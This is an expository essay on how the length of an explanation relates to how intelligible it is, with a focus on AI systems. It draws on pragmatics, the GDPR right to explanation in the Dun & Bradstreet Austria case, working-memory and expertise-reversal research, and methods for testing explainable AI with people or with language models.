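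The short message can be even worse if Bob thinks about why Alice chose it. He may reason that she would have mentioned Dana if Dana had been involved, and conclude that Dana wasn't. Harding and colleagues use this kind of reasoning in another example to show that an answer can be useful even if the listener already knows everything it says. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. When Alice tells him "because you were late", he can infer from her silence about the birthday that he needn't apologise for forgetting it.

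A message is redundant, on this account, if a shorter one would serve the listener just as well. Suppose a thatched house burned down during a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. Bob, who lives nearby, is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because the roof was thatched" is all he needs to hear, because adding the drought wouldn't change what he should do. A neighbour who was thinking of moving somewhere wetter would want to hear about the drought instead. Redundancy also depends on what the listener expects. If everyone knows that Dana usually takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does, then "Charlie took it" is almost as useful to Bob as naming both.

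Wording matters even when two messages refer to the same thing. If a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year, most people would rather hear that "the short circuit" caused the fire. But someone who knows all about the event, but not that people call it a short circuit, would find "the most noteworthy event of the year" easier to understand. Harding and colleagues conclude that length is "at best an imperfect heuristic" for the simplicity that listeners care about.

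Their model makes this conclusion precise but not easy to apply. It represents the cost of each message as a single number, with no way to determine that number for a particular reader. The listener's effort also affects only Alice's choice of message. The formula for an explanation's quality has no term for effort, so it gives the same score to two phrases that Bob would eventually interpret in the same way, even if one took him much longer.

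### Relative doesn't mean arbitrary

A text can be intelligible to Bob and unintelligible to his neighbour, but whether each of them understands it is still a matter of fact, not opinion. Intelligibility depends on both the text and the reader, whereas a word count depends only on the text. Similarly, whether a shoe fits depends on the wearer's foot as well as the shoe's length, and one can check the fit by watching the wearer walk.

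Once we specify who an explanation is for and what task they will use it for, we can test its intelligibility in the same way. The health line could give 20 new nurses the rules that use the name "night illness" and another 20 the rules written out in full, have them all decide the same 50 calls, and record their errors and times. It could repeat the test with experienced nurses. If the new nurses did better with the written-out rules and the experienced nurses did better with the name, the results wouldn't contradict each other, because each test would measure intelligibility for a different group. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the user's expertise as one of the factors that distinguish explanation tasks.

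A test of whether people understand an explanation can't determine which people to test. A company could truthfully report that its engineers understand an explanation meant for its customers. Whom to test depends on the explanation's purpose, which the law sometimes specifies.

### A legal right to a concise and intelligible explanation

Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires organisations to give people information about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". They must also use clear and plain language, particularly when they address a child. Like Grice, the law lists being concise and being intelligible as separate requirements, so a text could meet one and fail the other.

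The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019, an Austrian court found that this brief explanation didn't enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also seemed inconsistent with the decision, since it showed her to have very good credit standing.

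Another Austrian court then had to decide what the company must tell her, and it appointed an expert. He asked for much more: the data, the mathematical formula, the value that CK had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

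The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the law required. The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how it used them.

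In the judgment, the explainee is the person affected by the decision, and the main purpose of the explanation is to let her state her point of view and contest the decision. The Court suggested that, in a case like CK's, telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is close to Miller's contrastive answer, with getting the contract as the foil. Suppose the company told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether it had her moving date right, which a page of formulas might not have prompted her to do.

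But that sentence alone would not always be enough. If the company had also counted her sex against her, an answer that mentioned only her address would hide the point she might most want to contest. The duty to make clear which data it used guards against this, though it makes the explanation somewhat longer.

The judgment sets no word limit and no test of comprehension, so national courts have to decide in each case whether an explanation is concise and intelligible enough. But a judge has legal training and can appoint an expert, and so may easily follow an explanation that CK could not use.

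## How does a reader's prior knowledge change what is easy to follow?

A judge may follow an explanation that CK could not use, partly because the judge has seen most of its terms before. Familiar terms take up less room in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about, so how much fits depends on what the person has already learned.

### Working memory holds a few chunks

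In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) says he first supposed that immediate memory could hold a fixed amount of information, measured in bits like description length. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and people can usually repeat back about seven of them, or 23 bits in total. A word picked at random from 1,000 short English words carries about 10 bits, so if the limit were 23 bits, people could repeat back only two or three. But when a researcher named Hayes read out lists at one item per second, people repeated back about five words. They repeated back about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, although a 23-bit limit would allow 23.

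The number of items people could remember changed much less than it would if memory held a fixed amount of information. George Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains.

What counts as a chunk depends on what a person has learned. He noted that the five words could be described as 15 speech sounds, but people who know English hear five words. Similarly, CIAFBINSA is three chunks only for someone who has heard of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

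A new chunk also takes time to become useful. In an experiment George Miller reports, Sidney Smith taught people to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers. In the version with groups of three, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so the 18 digits 101000100111001110 become 504716, which most people can remember. After five or ten minutes of study, people could repeat back more binary digits than before, but fewer than expected from the arithmetic. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people lose part of the next group while still translating the last one. A new nurse who is still translating "night illness" may lose track of the rest of a rule in the same way. Smith drilled himself on the codes until he could repeat back about 40 binary digits without error.

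The best-known evidence that experts remember larger chunks comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chessboard for five seconds to a master, a strong club player and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put back about 16 correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the others, though later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even then. The master did better on real positions because he recognised groups of pieces he had seen in many other games, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and not simply because he could hold more pieces in memory.

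### Why "seven items" sets no limit on words or rules

Later estimates of the limit are lower than seven. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it is closer to four chunks when people can't rehearse or group the items. George Miller suspected that the sevens he kept finding were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

None of the experiments supports turning one of these numbers into a design guideline, such as a maximum of seven rules per explanation. The limit applies to chunks, and a rule that is one chunk for an experienced nurse may be six for a new one. It also applies only to what a person has to hold in mind at once. A dispatcher can check 50 independent rules on a sheet of paper one at a time, but might not be able to follow a single sentence with five unfamiliar abbreviations.

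### Guidance that helps beginners and hinders experts

If learning turns many items into one, a passage that a beginner needs may be unnecessary for someone more experienced. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews several dozen comparisons of teaching materials and finds that such passages can hinder experienced learners, a result called the expertise reversal effect.

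In a 1998 study, Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller gave some trainees electrical wiring diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them and gave others the diagrams alone. At first, the trainees with the text learned much more. This advantage shrank as the trainees gained experience over several sessions, and by the end the diagrams alone led to better results. Experienced trainees also rated the diagrams alone as easier to learn from.

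The table gives four of the results Kalyuga collected. Each number is an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A positive number means people learned more from the version with built-in help.

| Version with built-in help | Compared with | Beginners | More knowledgeable learners | Did the help add material? |
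|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text (fault-finding test) | Diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 | Yes |
| Animated engineering diagram with narration | Diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 | Yes |
| Gas simulation with pictures and symbols | Symbols alone | 1.60 | −1.39 | Yes |
| Text with each definition above its word | Same text with a glossary at the end | 1.08 | −0.79 | No |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence about length, because the longer version contained everything in the shorter one. The extra words helped beginners a great deal but hindered people who already knew the subject.

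The glossary experiments by Yeung and colleagues show that the effect can occur without a difference in length. All the students received the same text and definitions, and only the placement of the definitions varied. Younger students understood more when each definition was above its word, while university students understood more when the definitions were all at the end. A beginner who turns to a glossary at the end must remember the definition while finding the way back to the sentence. Someone who knows most of the words can ignore that glossary, but can hardly avoid reading definitions placed within the text.

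Kalyuga explains the other reversals in a similar way. Experienced learners already understand the diagram in their own way, so when a text explains it again, they have to work out how the text fits with what they know. That takes up working memory they could have used to learn something new. Beginners lack that understanding, so without the text they would have to search for an answer by trial and error.

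How much a reader must know to count as an expert depends on the task. Middle-school chemistry students used a gas simulation that showed how temperature, pressure and volume are related, either with words and numbers only or with added pictures, such as burners for temperature. Students who knew more science did better without the pictures when only two of the three quantities were involved, but the pictures helped everyone when all three were involved.

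Not every advantage reversed with training. In one experiment, trainees learned to write programs for relay circuits by studying worked examples or by solving problems themselves. The advantage of studying examples fell from 0.90 at first to 0.23 after training. Many of the groups in these studies had only 20 or 30 members, so the individual numbers are rough.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a larger meta-analysis from 2025, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, that found the same pattern across 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned more with a high level of support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with a low level, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

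These averages don't measure the effect of length, because support can take many forms. In *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, for example, students who knew little gained the best conceptual understanding from worked examples, while those who knew more gained it from formulating arguments themselves. Neither activity is a shorter version of the other.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) compared 93 students who learned about statistical data analysis with or without explanations. The experimenters turned some of the students into "experts" by giving them an introductory text with additional examples and illustrations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply their knowledge to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. The fuller introduction changed how useful the later explanations were, which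 suggests that the right length for part of a text depends on what the reader has already read.

Most of this research measured what people had learned by the end of a lesson, but someone who uses an explanation at work can often keep it in front of them and may not need to learn it. The results therefore apply more directly to a nurse training on the health line's rules than to one looking up a rule during a call.

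### Filling the gaps in a text

Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and their colleagues studied the same question with ordinary prose. Suppose the health line tells its staff: "Callers who report a rash go straight to a nurse. Meningitis moves fast." An experienced nurse immediately sees how the two sentences are connected. A fuller version would state the connection: "Callers who report a rash go straight to a nurse because a rash can be a sign of meningitis, an infection around the brain that can kill within hours." Researchers call the second version more coherent, or more cohesive, because it states the links between its ideas.

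The theory behind these studies distinguishes the textbase, a reader's mental record of what the text states, from the situation model, which combines those statements with what the reader already knows. After reading the fuller version, a new nurse could answer "Where do callers with a rash go?" from her textbase. She would need a situation model to decide what to do about a caller who has a stiff neck and no rash.

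McNamara and Kintsch expected that filling gaps in a text would help everyone build a textbase, but that knowledgeable readers might build a better situation model if the gaps were left in. To make sense of a text with gaps, readers have to call up their own knowledge, which connects it to what they are reading, but readers without that knowledge can't fill the gaps.

*Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes how McNamara's team made its science texts more coherent. The team replaced pronouns with nouns, linked new concepts to familiar ones, repeated key words from one sentence to the next, and added headings and sentences that tied each paragraph to the topic. Nearly all of these changes add words, so the more coherent texts were also longer.

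The results of a 1996 experiment matched the theory's predictions. On questions that required inference or problem-solving, readers who knew little did better with the fuller text, while readers who knew more did better with the one that had gaps. On questions about what the text stated, both groups did better with the fuller text. So whether the extra words harmed knowledgeable readers depended on the kind of question they had to answer.

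Other experiments by the same researchers had less clear results. Long and colleagues list three different results for questions that depend on the situation model. In some experiments, coherence had no effect. In one, the text with gaps helped knowledgeable readers and made no difference to the rest. In the 1996 experiment, the text with gaps helped knowledgeable readers but hindered the rest.

Long and colleagues ran their own test with stories of nearly equal length. They wrote two versions of each of 12 plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. The more coherent version gave the characters' full names and roles and defined terms such as "warp drive". It averaged 384 words, and the other averaged 350. In the first experiment, 108 students read six of the stories in one version and then had to recognise sentences from them. The test sentences were identical in both versions, so any difference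 had to come from the text around them.

The students also said whether they remembered reading a sentence or merely knew that they had. Long and colleagues treat detailed recollection as a sign that the reader had built a situation model, and a feeling of familiarity as a sign of a textbase. The effect of coherence on recollection depended on how well the students knew *Star Trek*. In a second experiment, which estimated recollection and familiarity by another method, the effect on familiarity did not depend on this knowledge. This is evidence that 34 words of background can affect readers differently, but recognising a sentence is very different from being able to use an explanation.

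A larger study by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, did not find the effect. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), they gave 511 high-school students a reading test, half on ecosystems and half on women's suffrage. They made the texts more or less cohesive by adding or removing connecting words and repeated terms. Students averaged 15.21 out of 33 points with the more cohesive ecosystems texts and 14.95 with the less cohesive ones. For women's suffrage, the averages were 11.19 and 11.36. Students who knew more about the subject scored considerably higher, but their knowledge didn't change the effect of cohesion on either test.

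Cohesion had a small positive effect on the women's suffrage test after the analysis accounted for reading skill and prior knowledge. McCarthy and colleagues also note that they didn't check whether their edits were relevant to the questions. Another possible reason for the difference is that connecting words can't supply missing knowledge. "Because" won't help a new nurse much if nobody tells her what meningitis is. McNamara's earlier texts had explained unfamiliar concepts as well as linking sentences.

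Reading skill also affects the result. Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara reported in 2007 that knowledgeable readers who were also skilled readers did better with the more cohesive text after all. It is fairly safe to conclude that readers who lack background knowledge often need a fuller text. The claim that a fuller text harms readers who have that knowledge is weaker for prose than for diagrams. These readers may spend a few more seconds reading without benefiting from the additions.

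### Knowing the subject and knowing machine learning

An explanation of an AI system may require two kinds of knowledge that the same person rarely has. Suppose the health line's program puts a caller through and gives the reason as "RR 28: +0.7 log-odds". A nurse knows that RR is the respiratory rate and that 28 breaths a minute is fast for an adult, but not that adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. A data scientist understands the log-odds but not "RR 28".

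The health line could lengthen its explanation for both of them, but it would have to add different words for each. The nurse needs to be told that "this roughly doubles the odds that the caller should speak to a nurse", and the data scientist that "the caller is breathing unusually fast". A caller with neither kind of knowledge needs both additions, and the father in the earlier example might also want to know why fast breathing matters. A study that compares "experts" with "lay people" can therefore be hard to interpret unless it specifies what the experts know.

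In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin gave people four common types of explanation for a model's predictions in two tasks. In one, the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, which participants felt they knew something about. In the other, it predicted what kind of trees covered a piece of land, which they felt they knew less about. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when they should. In the forest task, many of the explanations helped with none of these. In the reoffending task, an explanation that showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction did better. Knowledge of the subject is a likely reason, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the experiment didn't compare foresters with other people on the same task.

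*The Who in XAI*, by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, compared how people with and without a background in AI responded to robots that explained their actions in words or in numbers taken from the robot's decision procedure. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to think they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, while people without one tended to take numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence. The study measured people's perceptions, so it doesn't show which group could have predicted what the robot would do next.

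In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert tested how well experts and lay users understood the same explanations of a model's predictions, presented as either a chart or text. They found large differences between the groups. Lay users preferred the charts but understood the text better. They understood a combination of the two better than the chart alone, and found it no harder to use. Adding text to a chart makes the explanation longer, so this result resembles the one for beginners with wiring diagrams.

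A much larger recent experiment shows how rewriting can help readers who lack the background, although its texts weren't explanations of AI systems. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, had a language model simplify 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They instructed it to keep all the information and used other models to check for omissions and distortions. 4,563 people read the original passages, the simplified ones or both, and answered multiple-choice questions about them.

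People who read the original texts answered 44.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and people who read the simplified versions answered 48.2 per cent correctly. The gain was largest for biomedical research articles, at 14.6 percentage points, probably because these are written for specialists and leave out more of what a general reader needs. When people could no longer look at the text while answering, they made more mistakes with both versions, but the gain from simplification remained about four percentage points. That suggests that having less to remember was not the main reason the simplified versions helped.

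Guidroz and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied the subject of the passages, because their pilot studies suggested that such people might answer from their own knowledge. This made the test fairer for general readers, but the results can't show whether a biologist would also have found the simplified biology passages easier, or would have wanted the technical terms.

The health line could separate the two kinds of knowledge by giving the same explanations to four groups: nurses who have studied machine learning, nurses who haven't, data scientists who have worked in a hospital, and data scientists who haven't. It would have to ask them what the program would do in cases that the explanations don't mention. The program may act differently from a good nurse, so a nurse couldn't predict its answer from nursing knowledge alone and would have to understand the explanation.

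## How can intelligibility be tested?

One way to test whether nurses understand a program's explanations is to ask them what the program will do in new cases. There are several other tests, which differ in the resources they require and in what a good result shows. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the tests into a framework that researchers still use widely, but most papers on explainable AI report no test with people.

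Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. The definition doesn't specify who that person is or how to tell whether the terms are understandable. At the time, researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application or declared a type of model interpretable and looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches seemed reasonable to Doshi-Velez and Kim, but both relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". That notion isn't enough to determine whether two models of the same type are equally interpretable, or whether every application needs the same kind of explanation.

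### What people need explanations for

Some systems, such as machines that sort letters by postcode, need no explanation because their mistakes do little harm and people have checked them thoroughly in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't state everything they want from a system, a condition they call incompleteness.

One of their examples is a clinical program that tries to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking their medicine. It may do well by its own measure and still give poor advice. This incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do that for a consideration nobody thought to include. Safety and fairness raise the same problem, since nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, and a lender may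 want fair decisions without being able to define fairness in code.

If explanations are meant to help people notice what a program has overlooked, they can be tested on whether they do. Suppose a program recommends a drug without considering the patient's habits. "This drug lowers cholesterol the most" is short and easy to understand, but a doctor who reads it might not realise that the program ignored those habits. A list of everything the program considered would be longer but might make the omission obvious. A researcher could compare the two explanations by counting how many doctors spot the problem with each.

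### Three levels of evaluation

That experiment belongs to the most demanding of the framework's three levels, application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do a real task. The health line could have its own nurses handle calls with different explanations and count the callers they misdirect. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also measure how well people do with explanations written by other people, as a baseline. Success at this level is strong evidence because the study directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. But such a study takes a lot of experts' time and needs careful design. Researchers can reduce the time and effort by giving the experts a shorter or partial version of the task.

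In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essential features of the real one. The participants can be members of the public, who are easier to find than nurses and cost less. This method suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. The experiments with imaginary aliens used it. The drawback is that the participants and the task differ from the real users and the real task.

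The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no human participants. Researchers calculate a proxy such as sparsity (how few features or conditions a model uses) and show that their method improves it. This costs almost nothing, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the proxy, for example in human-grounded experiments. They also allow it when a method is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

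The courier firm could test whether the number of terms is a good proxy for intelligibility by writing rules of many sizes and checking whether dispatchers make fewer mistakes, or answer faster, when there are fewer terms. A positive result would justify using the count for that task and those readers, but not for people who have to memorise the rules or newcomers who don't know the firm's vocabulary.

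### Four ways to question a reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and forced choice for human-grounded tests. A fourth task, verification, is common in later experiments. The table applies each task to the courier firm's rules and gives one way a dispatcher could do well on it without understanding the rules.

| Task | Question to the dispatcher | How the test can mislead |
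|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | It is snowing and the parcel is large. What will the program send? | If most test cases have calm weather, "a bicycle" is usually right. |
| Verification | It is snowing, the parcel is large, and the program sent a van. Does that fit the rules? | Someone who knows that large parcels never go by van can ignore the weather. Guessing is right half the time. |
| Counterfactual simulation | It is snowing and the program sent a truck. What would have to change for it to send a bicycle? | "The snow would have to stop" is right on a still day, even if the dispatcher doesn't know that wind counts too. |
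| Forced choice | Which of these two versions of the rules is better? | The dispatcher may choose a version that they can't apply. |

Forward simulation comes closest to measuring comprehensibility, because it counts the mistakes people make when predicting new cases. But people may predict correctly from common sense, so researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanation. Verification questions are quicker to answer and resemble the work of someone who checks a program's decisions. Counterfactual questions make the reader work backwards from the outcome, as CK would have to do to find out what would get her the phone contract. Forced choice measures plausibility, which is why Fürnkranz and colleagues used it.

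Some programs sort words into topics. To check whether a topic makes sense to people, researchers add a word that doesn't belong and ask people to find it. Most people could pick out "invoice" from "rain, snow, wind, invoice, fog". Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as a kind of forward simulation, because the person has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one.

None of the first three tasks measures effort unless the researcher also records how long people take.

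### Predicting which explanations will work

Testing every explanation on every task would take far too many experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a score in each cell for how well people did that task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

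They suggest looking for a small number of hidden factors behind the scores, with techniques like those that predict which films a viewer will enjoy. In a simple version with two factors, each task t has two numbers, a and b, and each method m has two numbers, c and d, such that

score(t, m) ≈ a × c + b × d

Suppose the table covers 100 tasks and 50 methods. It has 5,000 cells, but the approximation describes them with only 300 numbers, two for each task and two for each method. If the approximation held, researchers could estimate those numbers from some of the cells and predict the other cells. But filling even one cell requires an experiment in a real application.

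Doshi-Velez and Kim also guess at what the factors might be, and researchers could test these guesses more easily with simplified tasks. Some of the factors concern the user's situation. A nurse trying to prevent a medical error at the bedside and a moderator checking a social media post both have to decide about a single case quickly, so they may need similar explanations. A scientist looking for general patterns in a large body of data may have hours or days to study a model. If longer explanations help more when people have more time to read them, one length is unlikely to suit all three.

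Expertise is another likely factor. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize, without testing it, that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger and more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. This need not contradict the experiments in which experienced trainees did better without the text on their wiring diagrams, since the hypothesis is about preference rather than performance. The text also repeated what the diagrams showed, whereas the extra parts of a larger model may let experts check it against what they know.

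Their remaining guesses concern the explanation itself. They list the form and number of its cognitive chunks, and also how the chunks are arranged. Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a reader has to process at once, and an explanation can define a new unit and then use it, as the health line did with "night illness". How the chunks combine may also matter. "The higher the fever, the higher the risk" is probably easier to use than a rule in which the risk rises, falls and rises again, even if both rules use only one feature.

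### How often researchers test people

Researchers have used the third level of the framework much more than the other two. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with methods for evaluating explanations without experiments on people, and sorted the methods into 41 groups. Parsimony is one of the seven qualities they use to classify the methods. Several earlier reviews they list have a similar category, under names such as complexity, simplicity or sparsity.

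People can't always judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A heat map, for instance, is meant to mark the parts of a picture that influenced a model's decision. If it highlights the grass instead of the dog, a viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the grass or the map is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore want computed measures for faithfulness, but they still regard tests with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help people. A program can also calculate parsimony, but researchers usually value it because they expect people to find small explanations easier, which only tests with people can confirm.

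Tests with users can also compare models of different types, which measures of model size can't do. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) summarises work by Adrien Bibal and Benoît Frénay that makes this point.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team checked those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, had tested people.

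The true share is probably much higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", and a paper that used only that phrase would have counted as having no test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five had evaluated a method with users. One in five is probably the better estimate for papers that propose a new method.

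Some of the 128 tests were weak. Suh and colleagues found many that only asked people whether they thought something was explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some papers that did not test anyone implied that a method was obviously intuitive because its explanations were concise.

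### Tests that reward persuasion

More testing won't help if the tests favour the wrong explanations. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the system as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which are less faithful in order to suit the reader. People tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a test with people can give a higher score to an explanation that repeats the mistake. Researchers then imitate the explanations that scored well, which spreads the bias.

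Suppose the nurses believe that the health line's program puts through every caller with a rash, but it ignores rashes in adults. In a forced choice, they would probably pick an explanation that repeats their belief over an accurate one. Forward simulation would reveal the error if the researcher marks the answers against what the program does and includes enough adults with rashes. If only two of the 100 test calls come from such adults, the false explanation would lower the nurses' scores by at most two points.

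An explanation can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate, as Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the language model GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. When they could also read the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Sometimes a plausible detail in the explanation led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. If the study had measured only confidence, the explanations would have looked very helpful.

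One of Herman's two proposed remedies is to produce the explanation in two steps, first making it as faithful as possible and then adapting it to people. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut everything below the tenth level. Cutting counts as persuasion in Herman's sense because it gives up faithfulness to help the reader, but separating the steps lets the researcher measure how much faithfulness was lost.

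The other remedy is to write the user's beliefs into the formula that the explanation has to minimise, by adding the term

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

The sum runs over a set of cases, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. If 1 means "put through to a nurse" and 0 means "don't", and the explanation and the users disagree about three calls, the sum is 3. With C at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. The penalty pulls the explanation towards what users already think, but openly and by a known amount. Herman concedes that finding out what users know is expensive and will give an incomplete result.

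### Crowd workers and simplified tasks

Many experiments recruit participants through online marketplaces for small paid tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants may judge an explanation differently from the people who will use it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a program that recognises bullmastiffs. Someone who knows little about dogs may give a high score to an explanation that highlights features common to all dogs, while an expert would look for features that distinguish a bullmastiff. Results can also vary between groups of participants. Suh and colleagues worry that college students, too, may judge explanations meant for pilots or doctors differently from those professionals.

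Doshi-Velez and Kim's partial answer is that the claim should match the test. An experiment with crowd workers can support a claim about how people in general read rules, but a claim that an explanation helps doctors make diagnoses must be tested with doctors.

Even with the right people, a simplified task may produce different results from the real one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using pictures of 24 plates of food. By "proxy tasks" they mean simplified tasks for people, not counts like sparsity. In one experiment, participants predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate as having more than a certain percentage of fat among its nutrients. In another, participants made that judgment themselves, with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates. Its explanations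 either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. People who made the decision themselves trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients, although they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. A designer who had tested only the prediction task would have been wrong about which explanation users would like.

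Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference, because forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or ignore it. The two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, only the people predicting the AI's answers were told how much fat each plate contained. If attention is the reason, forward simulation still measures whether people can follow an explanation when they try. But it can't show whether they will try, and a busy nurse may be less willing to read ten lines than a paid participant.

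### Can language models stand in for readers?

Since tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried to simulate the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the participants' tasks and compared the algorithms' results with those of people, including 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each kind of explanation. More recently, researchers have given the explanations to language models and asked them to answer as participants would.

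Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a study by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne with seven language models in place of people. The original participants had read explanations of an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did best on predicting the app's decisions and worst on how confident people felt. The comparison used only one study, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that it might have been in the models' training data.

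Agreement was lower when Hong and Roth compared individual answers. Their language model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 50. Explanations also seemed to help the models much more than people, raising average accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, but by two for people. The comparison is rough because the models' averages include explanations that people didn't see, but a researcher who had relied on the models would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people.

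A model may also answer correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of other programs, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. They chose the test cases so that these programs were wrong half the time. A model that ignored the program and always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, the models scored above 70 per cent when they knew only the task and the possible answers, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the programs' mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words that favour that answer, such as "teeth", and another with words that count against it, such as "professor", but both led to the same average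 score.

Hiding the names of the occupations behind labels such as "Class 0" created a different problem, because an explanation that only identified Class 0 as "surgeon" beat all the real methods without describing how the program worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test, as well as more cases in which the program is wrong and tasks that a model can't easily solve alone. They tested models with up to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones have, and larger models might behave differently.

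Outside explainable AI, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who used the same AI agent for the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, complained less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. The paper recommends simulation for quick, repeatable comparisons but concludes that claims about real users need to be checked separately with people.

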